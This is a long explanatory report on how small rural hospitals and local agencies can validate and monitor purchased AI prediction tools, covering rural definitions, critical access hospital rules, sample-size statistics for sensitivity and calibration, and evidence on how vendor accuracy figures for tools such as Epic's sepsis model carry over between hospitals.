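# Overseeing AI in sparsely populated regions: few cases, missing outcomes and small staffs

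## What overseeing an AI tool requires, and what a sparse region lacks

Hospitals, clinics and local governments in sparsely populated regions are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) tools, such as software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, drafts doctors' notes or sorts insurance claims. Most of them buy the tools from outside suppliers. Overseeing a tool means checking whether it is accurate enough where it is used, catching its mistakes, and learning whether people fare better or worse because of it. This requires cases, staff and records, and sparsely populated regions are often short of all three. Most of the published evidence concerns health care in the rural United States, so applying it to county offices or other countries relies largely on inference.

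One such buyer, Central Montana Medical Center, has 25 beds and serves about 7,000 people, according to the American Hospital Association's *Rural Hospitals and the AI Advantage* (2026), a report sponsored by a seller of AI billing services. Its doctors place a phone in the examination room, and an AI tool listens to the visit and writes the note. The hospital's chief executive advises his peers to verify such products by asking clinicians whether their lives have become easier. That is a sensible way to test whether a tool is useful, but it would not show how often a note leaves out a drug allergy.

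### Three tasks

The first task is local validation, which means measuring a tool's accuracy on a site's own cases before the tool goes into use. A site is one place that uses the tool, such as a hospital, clinic or county office. For example, a hospital might validate a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The hospital runs the tool on past admissions, then compares each warning with the reference outcome, which is what was later established about whether the patient had sepsis. Validation requires cases, and above all events, which are cases where the thing the tool predicts or detects really occurs.

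A supplier's own accuracy figures are a weak substitute for local testing. Widely used models for sepsis and hospital readmission perform differently from one facility to another, even within a single health system, according to *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025), a survey of published research.

While the tool is in use, someone who can recognise its errors must have time to look for them. For a drafted note, that person is the doctor who was in the room. Central Montana reassures patients that it does not keep the recordings, which is good for privacy but leaves the doctor's memory as the main thing to check the note against. A sepsis tool is harder to check, because it gives no warning when it misses a case, so nothing prompts a nurse to take a second look.

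Monitoring means repeatedly checking a tool's accuracy and effects after it has come into use. It requires follow-up records that show what happened to the patients, including those who left for another hospital. The site has to keep collecting these records because accuracy can drift as the tool, the patients or local practice change, so a successful validation in January is poor evidence of how the tool performs the following December. Brown and Davis suspect, but did not measure, that many rural medical centers lack the patients and analysts to adapt a model or maintain it over time.

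### Accuracy in small numbers

Discrimination is how well a tool ranks cases with the event above cases without it. Suppose a tool gives risks of 30% and 10% to two patients who turn out to have sepsis, and 20%, 8% and 5% to three who do not. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who does not. The tool ranks five of these pairs correctly and one wrongly, where it gave 10% to the patient with sepsis and 20% to the patient without it. The C-statistic, the usual score for discrimination, is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which here is five sixths, or 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

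Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the tool gives 100 patients a risk of 10% each, about ten of them should have sepsis. If only five do, the tool is predicting twice the actual risk. Halving every prediction would correct this without changing how patients rank by risk, so a tool can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Poor calibration matters wherever staff act on a threshold, such as calling the doctor when the predicted risk is above 10%.

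Statisticians often summarise calibration with two numbers, an intercept and a slope, which they get by fitting observed outcomes to predicted risks on a log-odds scale. The ideal intercept is 0, and a lower value means the predictions are too high overall. In the example, the intercept is about −0.75. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low.

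Sensitivity is the share of true events that the tool flags. If ten patients have sepsis and the tool flags eight of them, its sensitivity is 80%. A tool that flagged every patient would score 100%, so the figure means little without a count of false alarms.

Eight out of ten is also a very rough measurement. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. Using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, the interval runs from 49% to 94% for eight out of ten, and from 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100. Both estimates are 80%, but the first is compatible with both an excellent tool and one that misses half of all cases. Because the ten are all sepsis patients, a thousand more admissions without sepsis would not narrow the range.

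### Who counts as living in a sparse region

A low-density region is an area with few people per unit of land, where services are small and far apart. US statistics include several categories close to this, and the number of people counted varies by tens of millions depending on which one is used.

The Census Bureau classifies areas as urban or rural by housing density. According to the simplified account in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications*, the bureau starts with blocks that have 425 housing units per square mile and adds neighbouring blocks with at least 200. The combined area is urban if it has at least 2,000 housing units or 5,000 people, and everything else is rural. Before the 2020 census, the bureau relied mainly on population density (1,000 people per square mile in the core, 500 around it), and a settlement needed only 2,500 residents to be urban.

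The federal Office of Management and Budget classifies whole counties as metropolitan or nonmetropolitan. A metropolitan area has a central county with an urban area of at least 50,000 people, plus outlying counties linked to it by commuting. Rural-urban continuum codes grade all counties from 1, the most urban, to 9, and researchers commonly treat codes 4 to 9 as rural. Codes 8 and 9 cover counties with an urban population below 5,000; those coded 8 border a metropolitan area and those coded 9 do not, according to the Southern Rural Development Center's *USDA ERS Releases Updated Rural-Urban Continuum Codes for U.S. Counties* (2024). The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Continuum Codes* notes that the 2023 edition adopted the Census Bureau's higher urban threshold. A town of 3,000 could therefore lose its urban status without any change in population.

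Commuting-area codes classify census tracts, a finer scale, by where residents travel to work. Of the ten main codes, only the tenth is labeled "rural". Brown and Davis's summary table stops at nine, so anyone relying on it would miss the code that matters most here.

The counts in this table come from the USDA Economic Research Service, including its *Rural-Urban Commuting Area Codes*. The total for codes 4 to 10 is a sum of the published figures.

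| Definition | People in 2020 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Rural by Census Bureau density | 66.3 million | 20.0% |
| Nonmetropolitan county | 45.9 million | 13.8% |
| Both of the above at once | 29.4 million | 8.9% |
| Commuting-area codes 4 to 10 | 55.5 million | 16.6% |
| Commuting-area code 10 only | 19.2 million | 5.7% |

About 83 million people are rural by at least one of the first two definitions, but barely a third of them are rural by both. More than half of the people the Census Bureau calls rural live in metropolitan counties. Brown and Davis report about 43 million rural Americans by continuum codes and about 56 million by a Medicare designation that includes borderline areas.

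The definition of "rural" affects where a finding applies. A study of nonmetropolitan hospitals can include one in a town of 40,000 and leave out an isolated clinic at the far edge of a metropolitan county. Commuting-area code 10 probably comes closest to meaning low population density. Its tracts cover 60% of US land and average about nine people per square mile, compared with nearly 1,600 in metropolitan cores. But the code records commuting, and the agency's map of Columbus, Ohio, has a code 10 tract just north of the urban core. No single definition suits every purpose, so a claim about "rural" sites needs to include the definition used.

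### What a critical access hospital is in law

Much of the evidence concerns critical access hospitals, a federal category of small US hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, pays these hospitals according to their costs, while it pays most others set rates. There are nearly 1,400 critical access hospitals, according to *Critical Access Hospitals Payment System* (2024), a briefing from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

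Short descriptions of critical access hospitals tend to blur the legal test. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Critical Access Hospitals (CAHs)*, for instance, lists "25 or fewer acute care inpatient beds" and a distance of more than 35 miles from another hospital, with a note that exceptions may apply. But *§ 485.620 Condition of participation*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows no more than 25 inpatient beds of any kind, including "swing" beds that can be used for either acute or nursing care. A separate eCFR provision excludes psychiatric and rehabilitation units of up to ten beds each from the count, so the building may hold 45 beds or more. Acute stays may not exceed an annual average of 96 hours, though an individual patient may stay longer.

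The eCFR's *§ 485.610 Condition of participation* requires the hospital to be in a rural area, or one the rules treat as rural, and more than 35 miles by primary road from the next hospital, or 15 miles where the terrain is mountainous or only secondary roads exist. A hospital is exempt from the distance test if its state certified it as a "necessary provider" before 2006.

The last of these exceptions, the state waiver, is the largest. According to MedPAC, it opened critical access status to almost all small rural hospitals, isolated or not, and fewer than 200 of today's critical access hospitals converted after states lost the power to grant waivers. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps the exemption in its memorandum *Critical Access Hospital (CAH) Evaluation of Compliance with the Rural and Distance* (2026). The memorandum also cites a 2013 federal inspector general's report whose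 title states that most critical access hospitals would fail the location rules if they had to enrol again. Malone and Budko (2026), in *Trends in Inpatient Revenue and Volume Among Critical Access Hospitals*, place 3.4% of their sample in urban areas by the federal rural health office's definition. Critical access status is therefore good evidence that a hospital is small but much weaker evidence that it is remote.

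### Few cases, few staff, long roads

Low density is easy to confuse with other conditions that make oversight hard. A rare-disease clinic in a large city may see a dozen patients a year, far too few to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely, but its specialists know the disease well and would probably notice an absurd recommendation. A hospital in a crowded, poor district may see enough sepsis cases in a few months for a decent validation but have nobody free to carry one out.

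Remote regions often have both few cases and few staff, and distance makes both problems worse. An expert cannot visit for just an hour, and when patients travel elsewhere for treatment, their outcomes are recorded in another institution's files. *Artificial intelligence in rural health care* (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025) describes rural health data as sparse, inconsistent and scattered across institutions, and reports that rural staff already fill several roles. It adds that critical access hospitals and rural clinics often have limited capacity for rigorous evaluation. It is a policy paper arguing for federal help, so it is better evidence of what people in the field worry about than of how common each shortage is.

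Fixing one of these shortages may not fix the others. Pooling records with forty other hospitals supplies more cases, but someone at each site still has to extract the records and act on the result. Hiring an analyst adds staff time but doesn't increase the number of sepsis patients. A specialist can offer judgement by video, but the hospital will still lack the records of a patient who went to another hospital two counties away.

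Not every sparse region has all of these shortages. Sanford Health, which the American Hospital Association calls the largest rural health system in the country, runs a virtual care centre that offers nearly 80 medical subspecialties to clinics and hospitals hundreds of miles away. Some of its patients had been driving 100 miles or more for follow-up visits. A hospital in that network is still remote, but it can draw on expertise that an independent hospital of the same size may not have. It seems better to check for each shortage separately than to assume that a sparse region has all of them.

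### Two invented hospitals

Two hypothetical hospitals illustrate the shortage of cases. The small one admits 900 patients a year, of whom 20 have sepsis, and the large one admits 18,000, of whom 400 have sepsis. The rate is about 2.2% in both, so they differ only in volume. The large hospital sees more than one sepsis case a day, while the small one sees one about every 18 days. The small hospital would need 20 years to see as many cases as the large one sees in a year.

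The invented small hospital is realistic, and if anything rather busy. The American Hospital Directory's *Central Montana Medical Center*, a commercial profile that draws on Medicare cost reports, lists 396 discharges for the real hospital in the year to June 2024, less than half the invented figure. At the invented sepsis rate, Central Montana would see about nine cases a year. Pick and Barclay's *2025 National CAH Quality Inventory & Assessment National Report*, which has answers from over 92% of critical access hospitals, reports that the median hospital averaged 2.9 patients a day in 2024. Malone and Budko found a mean of 7.2 that year. The two figures need not conflict, because busy hospitals pull a mean upward and the studies used different data. With stays of three or four days, the invented hospital would average between seven and ten patients a day, which is about the mean or above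 it and well over the median.

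## How many cases a local validation needs

Suppose the two invented hospitals use the same sepsis tool, and over one year it flags 80% of the sepsis cases at each. That is 16 of 20 cases at the small hospital and 320 of 400 at the large one. The 95% interval for the tool's sensitivity, by Wilson's method, runs from 58% to 92% at the small hospital and from 76% to 84% at the large one. At the small hospital, the tool could therefore be missing anywhere from one case in twelve to about two in five.

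### Why events matter more than admissions

The small hospital's other 880 patients did not have sepsis, so they help estimate the tool's false-alarm rate but not its sensitivity. If the tool wrongly flags 88 of them, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 8% to 12%, which is precise enough for most purposes. After a year, though, the hospital still knows rather little about how often the tool misses patients with sepsis.

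Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula for calculating in advance how many events a validation needs. The number is s(1 − s) divided by the square of the standard error, where s is the expected sensitivity. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance, and a 95% interval is usually about 3.92 standard errors wide. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no wider than 10 percentage points. For an expected sensitivity of 80%, that requires 246 events, or about 11,000 admissions at the invented sepsis rate. The large hospital would reach that number in seven or eight months and the small one in about twelve years.

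Even small places have plenty of events for some tools, though. Suppose a clinic has 5,000 appointments a year, patients miss 15% of them, and a tool predicts who will not turn up. The clinic would record 750 events a year and, by the calculation below, could check the tool's overall predictions in about a month. A county office that uses a tool to find fraudulent benefit claims might see five proven frauds a year, which would leave it worse off than the small hospital. It makes sense to estimate yearly events separately for each tool, since the size of the institution is a poor guide.

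Extra non-events make measures that compare events with non-events somewhat more precise. In simulations, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021, *External validation of clinical prediction models*) found that, for a given number of events, estimates of the C-statistic and the calibration slope were more precise when the event was rare, probably because each event then came with more non-events. The gain soon levels off, and by a standard formula for the C-statistic, a hospital with 20 events and 880 non-events would barely narrow its confidence interval by adding a million more non-events.

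### The rule of 100 events

The usual rule of thumb is that a validation needs at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against predicted risks. By that rule, the small hospital needs five years to collect enough cases for a validation, or ten for the curve.

Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, attribute the figure of 100 to two earlier groups. Harrell and colleagues suggested 100 events. Vergouwe and colleagues concluded that a study needs 100 events and 100 non-events for an 80% chance of detecting a specified drop in performance, such as a fall of 0.1 in the C-statistic.

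Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested the rule most directly, in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. They used the records of over two million patients from 364 general practices in the United Kingdom, and six published models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or diabetes. They treated each model's accuracy in the whole database as its true accuracy. Then they drew 10,000 random samples containing five events each, 10,000 containing ten, and so on up to 1,000 events, and compared each model's accuracy in the samples with its true accuracy.

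In over 80% of samples with 100 events, one model's C-statistic was within 5% of its true value of 0.79 (about 0.75 to 0.83). Estimating the calibration slope as closely took considerably more events. With ten events or fewer, the calibration curves were of little use. One model overestimated the risk of its highest-risk patients, and even samples with 1,000 events did not show the full extent of this. Collins and colleagues concluded that a validation needs at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

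They also collected examples of studies well below that number. One study tested a model of deaths after chest surgery on 155 patients, eight of whom died, and reported a C-statistic of 0.95 with an interval of 0.91 to 0.99. Another had a single event and reported 1.00, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00. A common formula for this interval contains the factor C(1 − C), which is zero for a perfect score, so a model that ranks a single event correctly by chance can get an interval with no width. Collins and colleagues found that 95% intervals for the C-statistic contained the true value about 95% of the time only when the number of events approached 200. A small site should therefore be wary of narrow intervals as well as wide ones.

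### Why statisticians moved on from the rule

The same number of events can give different precision, depending on the performance measure and the population. Snell and colleagues showed this with a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. With 100 events, the interval for the C-statistic was on average 0.09 wide, which is fairly narrow, but the interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide. With 200 events, the slope's interval was still 0.33 wide. Narrowing it to 0.2 required 531 events, but only 400 in a different population where the condition was rarer and the predictions were spread differently.

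It takes more cases to estimate the calibration slope when a tool gives nearly everyone a similar risk than when its predictions range widely, because many different lines fit closely grouped points about equally well. Two tools used on the same patients can therefore need quite different numbers of events.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show what too few cases do to calibration. They took a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, and assumed that its predictions were exactly right. They then simulated 100 validations of 100 patients each, with about 43 events in each, and drew a calibration curve for each validation. On these curves, the observed frequency ranged from 0% to about 30% among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%. Chance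 alone made a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated in many of the runs. The small hospital would need more than two years to collect 43 sepsis cases.

Riley and colleagues propose instead a calculation fitted to the tool and the setting. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for outcomes that either happen or do not. Planners state the event rate they expect, how well they expect the tool to perform, how its predictions are spread, and how wide a confidence interval they would accept. They then calculate the number of patients needed for each of four performance measures and use the largest.

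The first measure is the observed/expected ratio, the number of events that happened divided by the number the tool predicted. The ideal is 1, and a ratio of 0.5 means the tool predicted twice as many events as occurred. The ratio serves the same purpose as the calibration intercept but is easier to read. The calibration slope is also needed, because the ratio can be 1 even when predictions are too high for some patients and too low for others.

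The C-statistic measures discrimination. The fourth measure is net benefit, which subtracts a weighted count of false positives from the count of true positives. The worse staff consider a missed case to be, the less each false positive counts. Both net benefit and the number of patients needed to estimate it depend on the risk threshold at which staff act.

In the 2024 article, validating the covid-19 model at an event rate of 43% takes 423 patients for the observed/expected ratio, 347 for the C-statistic and 949 for the calibration slope. Net benefit takes 38 patients if staff act at a risk of 10% and 407 if they act at 30%. To cover every measure, the validation therefore needs 949 patients, including 408 events. When Riley and colleagues simulated validations of that size, the calibration curves mostly varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Under the rule of 100 events, they would have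 varied by 20 to 25 points.

*TRIPOD+AI*, an international guideline for reporting prediction studies, now requires researchers to justify the sample size of a validation, according to *powerROC* (2025), a paper that introduces a web calculator for this purpose. *Predicting high health care use in patients with spinal disorder* used the tailored method to calculate a minimum of 3,085 patients and had about 35,000 available. The reporting requirement applies to published research, not to a hospital checking a purchased tool for its own use, but the sample size calculation is the same for both.

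### One calculation in full

The observed/expected ratio is the easiest of the four to work by hand. Statisticians calculate its interval on a logarithmic scale, where being too high by some factor and too low by the same factor are equally far from the ideal. The standard error of the log ratio is approximately

√((1 − p) / (np))

where n is the number of admissions and p is the event rate. The product np is simply the expected number of events. When events are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, and the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. Admissions have almost dropped out of the formula.

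Suppose the hospital would accept an interval from 0.8 to 1.25 for a tool that is in fact correct on average.

1. The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, and that of 0.8 is −0.223.
2. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error must be 0.223 / 1.96, or about 0.114.
3. Setting the formula equal to 0.114 and solving for n gives n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.114²). With p at 2.2%, n is about 3,400 admissions, including about 75 sepsis cases.

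The small hospital needs nearly four years for that, and the large one needs about ten weeks. Central Montana Medical Center, with 396 discharges in a year, would need between eight and nine years at the same sepsis rate.

At an event rate of 2.2%, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 means that the true average risk lies between about 1.8% and 2.8%, an error of about half a percentage point at most. The error can be larger for the high predictions that staff act on. In the same proportion, it turns a predicted 10% into a true 12.5%, which could matter if the threshold for calling a doctor lies in between. Meeting this target takes four years. A hospital that could accept an interval from 0.67 to 1.5 would need only about 1,030 admissions, or a little over a year, while one that wanted 0.9 to 1.1 would need almost 21 years. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases,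 so the choice of target greatly affects how long validation takes. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is subjective.

The supplier may also update the tool during those four years. If it does so after two years, the first 40 or so sepsis cases will have tested a version that the hospital no longer uses. The hospital could run the new version on the old admissions if it has kept the data and the supplier allows this. Otherwise it has to start counting cases again.

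Even when the current version of a model passes validation, the next version's performance can be very uncertain. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that ordinary intervals treat the model as fixed and leave out the chance variation involved in building it. They built a model of deaths after heart attacks from 1,231 patients, 99 of whom died, and tested it on 1,717 others, of whom 95 died. The ordinary interval for the calibration slope was 0.91–1.34. Including the uncertainty from building the model widened the interval to 0.67–1.58. A hospital judging the current version can use the first interval. If it expects the supplier to keep rebuilding the tool from samples of that size, the second is a better guide to future versions.

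### What the other measures require

Most of the other measures need more cases than the observed/expected ratio does. The table applies the published formulas to the two invented hospitals, assuming a tool with 80% sensitivity, a C-statistic of 0.80 and perfect calibration. The last column shows how long the small hospital would need to reach a reasonably narrow interval.

| Measure and true value | Small hospital after one year | Large hospital after one year | Target interval | Small hospital's wait |
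|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio, 1 | 0.65 to 1.54 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.8 to 1.25 | nearly 4 years |
| C-statistic, 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.1 wide | nearly 4 years |
| Calibration slope, 1 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 0.3 wide | about 7 years |
| Sensitivity, 80% | 58% to 92% | 76% to 84% | 10 points wide | about 12 years |

The row for the slope is the least certain because it is based on the assumption that the predictions, on the log-odds scale, follow bell curves of equal width among patients with and without sepsis. Riley and colleagues recommend that assumption only as a last resort, when planners do not know the real spread of the predictions.

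A published example with a similarly rare event suggests that the figures in the row are not too pessimistic. Riley and colleagues (2021) calculated that validating a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, with an event rate of 1.8%, requires 9,835 patients and 177 events. Estimating the calibration slope required the largest sample, and they expect this to be true of most validations. Estimating net benefit at a threshold of 8% required 116 events. The small hospital would wait almost nine years for 177 sepsis cases.

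Pavlou and colleagues give the most encouraging figures. Using their own formulas, they report that 40 to 280 events are enough to estimate the slope, depending on how well the tool discriminates and how common the event is. The small hospital could see 40 events in two years. But they aim for less precision. Their target standard error is 0.15, so if the true slope were 1, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.3. A slope of 0.7 would mean that the tool's predictions were considerably too extreme, and a slope of 1.3 that they were not extreme enough.

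Every figure so far also depends on the hospital knowing each patient's outcome. If it cannot confirm or rule out sepsis in a fifth of its suspected cases, it has fewer usable events and must wait longer to collect enough.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Others have often tested the tool before, and a hospital can use Bayesian statistics to build on their results. It expresses the earlier evidence as a range of plausible values, called a prior, then updates that range with its own cases and reports the remaining uncertainty.

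Suppose results from elsewhere suggest that the sepsis tool's sensitivity at a new site is about 80%, and very probably between 60% and 94%. In the simplest model, this prior carries the same weight as 20 sepsis cases of which the tool flagged 16, which in effect saves the small hospital a year of waiting for cases. At the hospital itself, the tool flagged 16 out of 20 cases. Combining the two gives 32 out of 40 and a range of about 67% to 91%, compared with 58% to 92% from the hospital's own cases alone.

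Now suppose the tool had flagged only 10 of the hospital's 20 cases. The 20 results alone give an interval from 30% to 70%, which excludes the expected 80%. Combining them with the prior gives a range from about 50% to 79% and a best estimate of 65%, halfway between the local 50% and the expected 80%. If the hospital resembles the places where others tested the tool, this adjustment is correct, since some of the ten misses were probably bad luck. If it differs from them, the combined estimate obscures a real local failure. Twenty cases cannot settle which is true, so the estimate depends on how similar the hospital judges itself to be to those places, on other grounds.

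In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to planning. They draw a plausible "true" performance from the prior, simulate a validation of a given size, record how wide the intervals are, and repeat this thousands of times. Planners can then choose a size that will probably give narrow enough intervals, whereas the older method gives a size at which the intervals are narrow enough on average.

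Sadatsafavi and colleagues use the example of an imagined new validation of the same covid-19 model in London. The prior came from about 70,000 patients in eight other UK regions. The older method required 1,056 patients. The Bayesian method required 1,064 to reach the same interval widths on average, and 1,181 to be 90% sure of reaching them. Unsurprisingly, the prior didn't reduce the number of patients needed at this stage, since the researchers use it only to plan the study and then judge the tool on the new data alone. They acknowledge that it seems odd to discard the earlier knowledge.

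In the same study, dropping the requirement for a precise calibration slope reduced the required sample from 1,181 to 522 patients, with little expected loss in the quality of the decision about whether to use the model. But at a 43% event rate, 522 patients include over 220 events, which is eleven years of sepsis cases at the small hospital, so the reduction would help a medium-sized hospital much more than a very small one.

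The example also assumes exchangeability, meaning that London can be treated as another random draw from the same family of regions. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest adjusting the prior where there is reason to expect a difference, for example in the event rate. A remote hospital with older patients and different equipment may have reason to expect a difference but no evidence on how large the adjustment should be.

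The same method can be run in reverse, which is probably its best use for a small hospital. The hospital enters the number of cases it has and finds out how wide its intervals are likely to be. The older formulas also allow this. If a year's work is likely to give an interval of 0.6 to 1.4 for the calibration slope, the hospital can decide beforehand whether that is worth an analyst's time.

### Checks within subgroups

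A tool can be accurate on average and still fail a particular group, such as the oldest patients or an ethnic minority. Checking the tool in one group takes as many events from that group as checking the whole tool takes from all patients. If a tenth of the sepsis cases come from the group, a hospital needs 750 cases in total to get the 75 required for the observed/expected ratio. The large hospital would need almost two years to collect them, and the small one about 38 years.

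In one year, the small hospital would see two sepsis cases from that group, too few to estimate the tool's sensitivity precisely. If the tool flags both, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 34% to 100%. If it flags only one, the interval runs from 9% to 91%.

Comparing two groups is harder than measuring one, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of both. Suppose the tool flags nine of ten men with sepsis and six of ten women. The gap is 30 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from 8 points in the women's favour to 60 points in the men's, so it could be due to chance. At the large hospital, with 200 cases in each group, the same gap would have an interval of about 22 to 38 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

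Checking many groups creates the opposite danger of finding a problem that does not exist. If the small hospital's 20 cases are divided into ten groups of two, and the tool's sensitivity is 80% for everyone, there is still about a one in three chance that it misses both cases in at least one group. A hospital that then restricts the tool for that group would be reacting to a chance result.

None of this makes subgroup failures less likely in small places, and they may be more likely if local people were scarce in the data used to build the tool. But one small site will rarely detect them from its own figures. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that planners can set separate precision targets for minority groups, which at least shows in advance whether there could be enough data to tell if the tool fails in those groups.

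### Is a small validation better than none?

Collins and colleagues advise against recommending or discarding a model based on a small validation. That is good advice for researchers, who can wait for a larger study, but a small hospital about to switch on a tool has to decide with the cases it has. For that hospital, 20 cases can be better than none, because some failures are so large that 20 events will expose them.

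Suppose the supplier claims a sensitivity of 80%, and the hospital decides beforehand to challenge the claim if the tool flags 12 or fewer of its 20 cases. If the claim is true, a result that poor has only about a 3% chance of occurring. The table shows how often this rule would catch a less sensitive tool.

| True sensitivity | Chance that the tool flags 12 or fewer of 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
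| 70% | 23% |
| 65% | 40% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 40% | 98% |

The rule is good at catching a tool that misses half of all cases or more, as could happen if the hospital's laboratory results never reach the software. It often fails to catch smaller shortfalls. A tool with a true sensitivity of 70% passes more than three times out of four, and about a quarter of the time it will flag 16 or more of the 20 cases and appear to confirm the supplier's claim. Even a tool that flags all 20 could have a true miss rate of one case in six.

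Calibration follows the same pattern. If the tool predicts twice as many cases as really occur, a year's data will show the error about 95% of the time. If it predicts 25% too many, the error will go undetected in a year's data roughly five times out of six.

Some gross failures show up without any events. Nine hundred admissions are plenty to show whether the tool flags a third of all patients, gives everyone nearly the same score, or produces no score for patients whose records lack a certain test. A hospital could find these faults within weeks and would be careless not to look for them.

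A failed check on 20 events is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, while a pass rules out only the worst possibilities. The danger is that people will overstate a pass when they report it. "We validated it on our own patients and it caught 80%" is true of the small hospital, but it suggests far more certainty than 20 cases can support. "It caught 16 of 20, so it probably catches somewhere between 58% and 92%" takes only one more line in the minutes, and it gives the next person figures to add to. If the tool has not changed and next year's result is the same, the hospital will have 32 out of 40 and an interval from 65% to 90%.

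## Whether evidence from larger places carries over

A hospital that sees 20 sepsis cases a year has to judge its tool mostly by what others have found elsewhere. The reasoning has three premises:

1. The tool was accurate at the places that tested it.
2. Patients, records and clinical practice here are similar enough to theirs.
3. Staff here will use the tool in the same way.

If all three hold, the hospital can expect similar benefits. If only the last one fails, the tool may be just as accurate but do less good.

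*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* (2026) calls a model generalisable if it stays accurate in a population that overlaps with the one it learned from, and transportable if it stays accurate in a separate population. A remote hospital unlike any that supplied the data needs a transportable model.

### What "accurate there" means

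The accuracy figures a buyer sees first usually come from the supplier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared such figures with independent tests. Epic Systems sells electronic health records to hospitals, along with prediction tools trained on data from a small number of hospitals. Patel and colleagues found 22 independent studies of these tools, covering over 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for five of the tools.

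| Epic tool | C-statistic reported by Epic | Pooled independent C-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool did about as well as Epic reported, but the sepsis tool did much worse. One likely reason is that Epic trained the sepsis tool on cases billed as sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill for it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A tool trained this way can be better at predicting billing than at predicting sepsis.

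Even an independent result depends on what the researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports a test of the second version of Epic's sepsis tool on 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The tool updates its prediction repeatedly during a stay. The C-statistic was 0.86 when the researchers used only each patient's highest prediction before sepsis began. When they counted every prediction, it fell to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%. Counting every prediction is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer each alert, but a buyer could easily see only the 0.86.

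### Event rates and the mix of patients

Suppose a tool flags 80% of sepsis cases and 10% of other patients wherever it is used. At a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 admissions produce 56 correct flags and 93 false ones, so 38% of flags are correct. At the invented small hospital, where 2.2% of patients have sepsis, a year of admissions produces 16 correct flags and 88 false ones, so 15% are correct. The tool's predicted risks may also be too high there, unless the patients' recorded characteristics account for the lower sepsis rate.

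A hospital with less sepsis may also have patients whom a sepsis prediction tool can rank more easily. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis tool at nine US hospitals in one network, in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The tool did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions, and more cancer patients. Patel and colleagues later obtained figures for each hospital from the researchers.

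| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At hospital A, the busiest of the nine, the tool ranked patients barely better than chance. The link between its performance and the sepsis rate depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, the correlation is only about −0.2. Hospitals H and I had almost the same number of encounters, but the tool scored 0.60 at H and 0.72 at I, so size is also a poor predictor of performance.

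Lyons and colleagues suggested that such tools may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. Patel and colleagues' figures for Epic's deterioration tool fit this explanation. Across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, the C-statistic ranged from 0.85 at a hospital where 1.3% of patients went to intensive care to 0.72 at one where 5.5% did.

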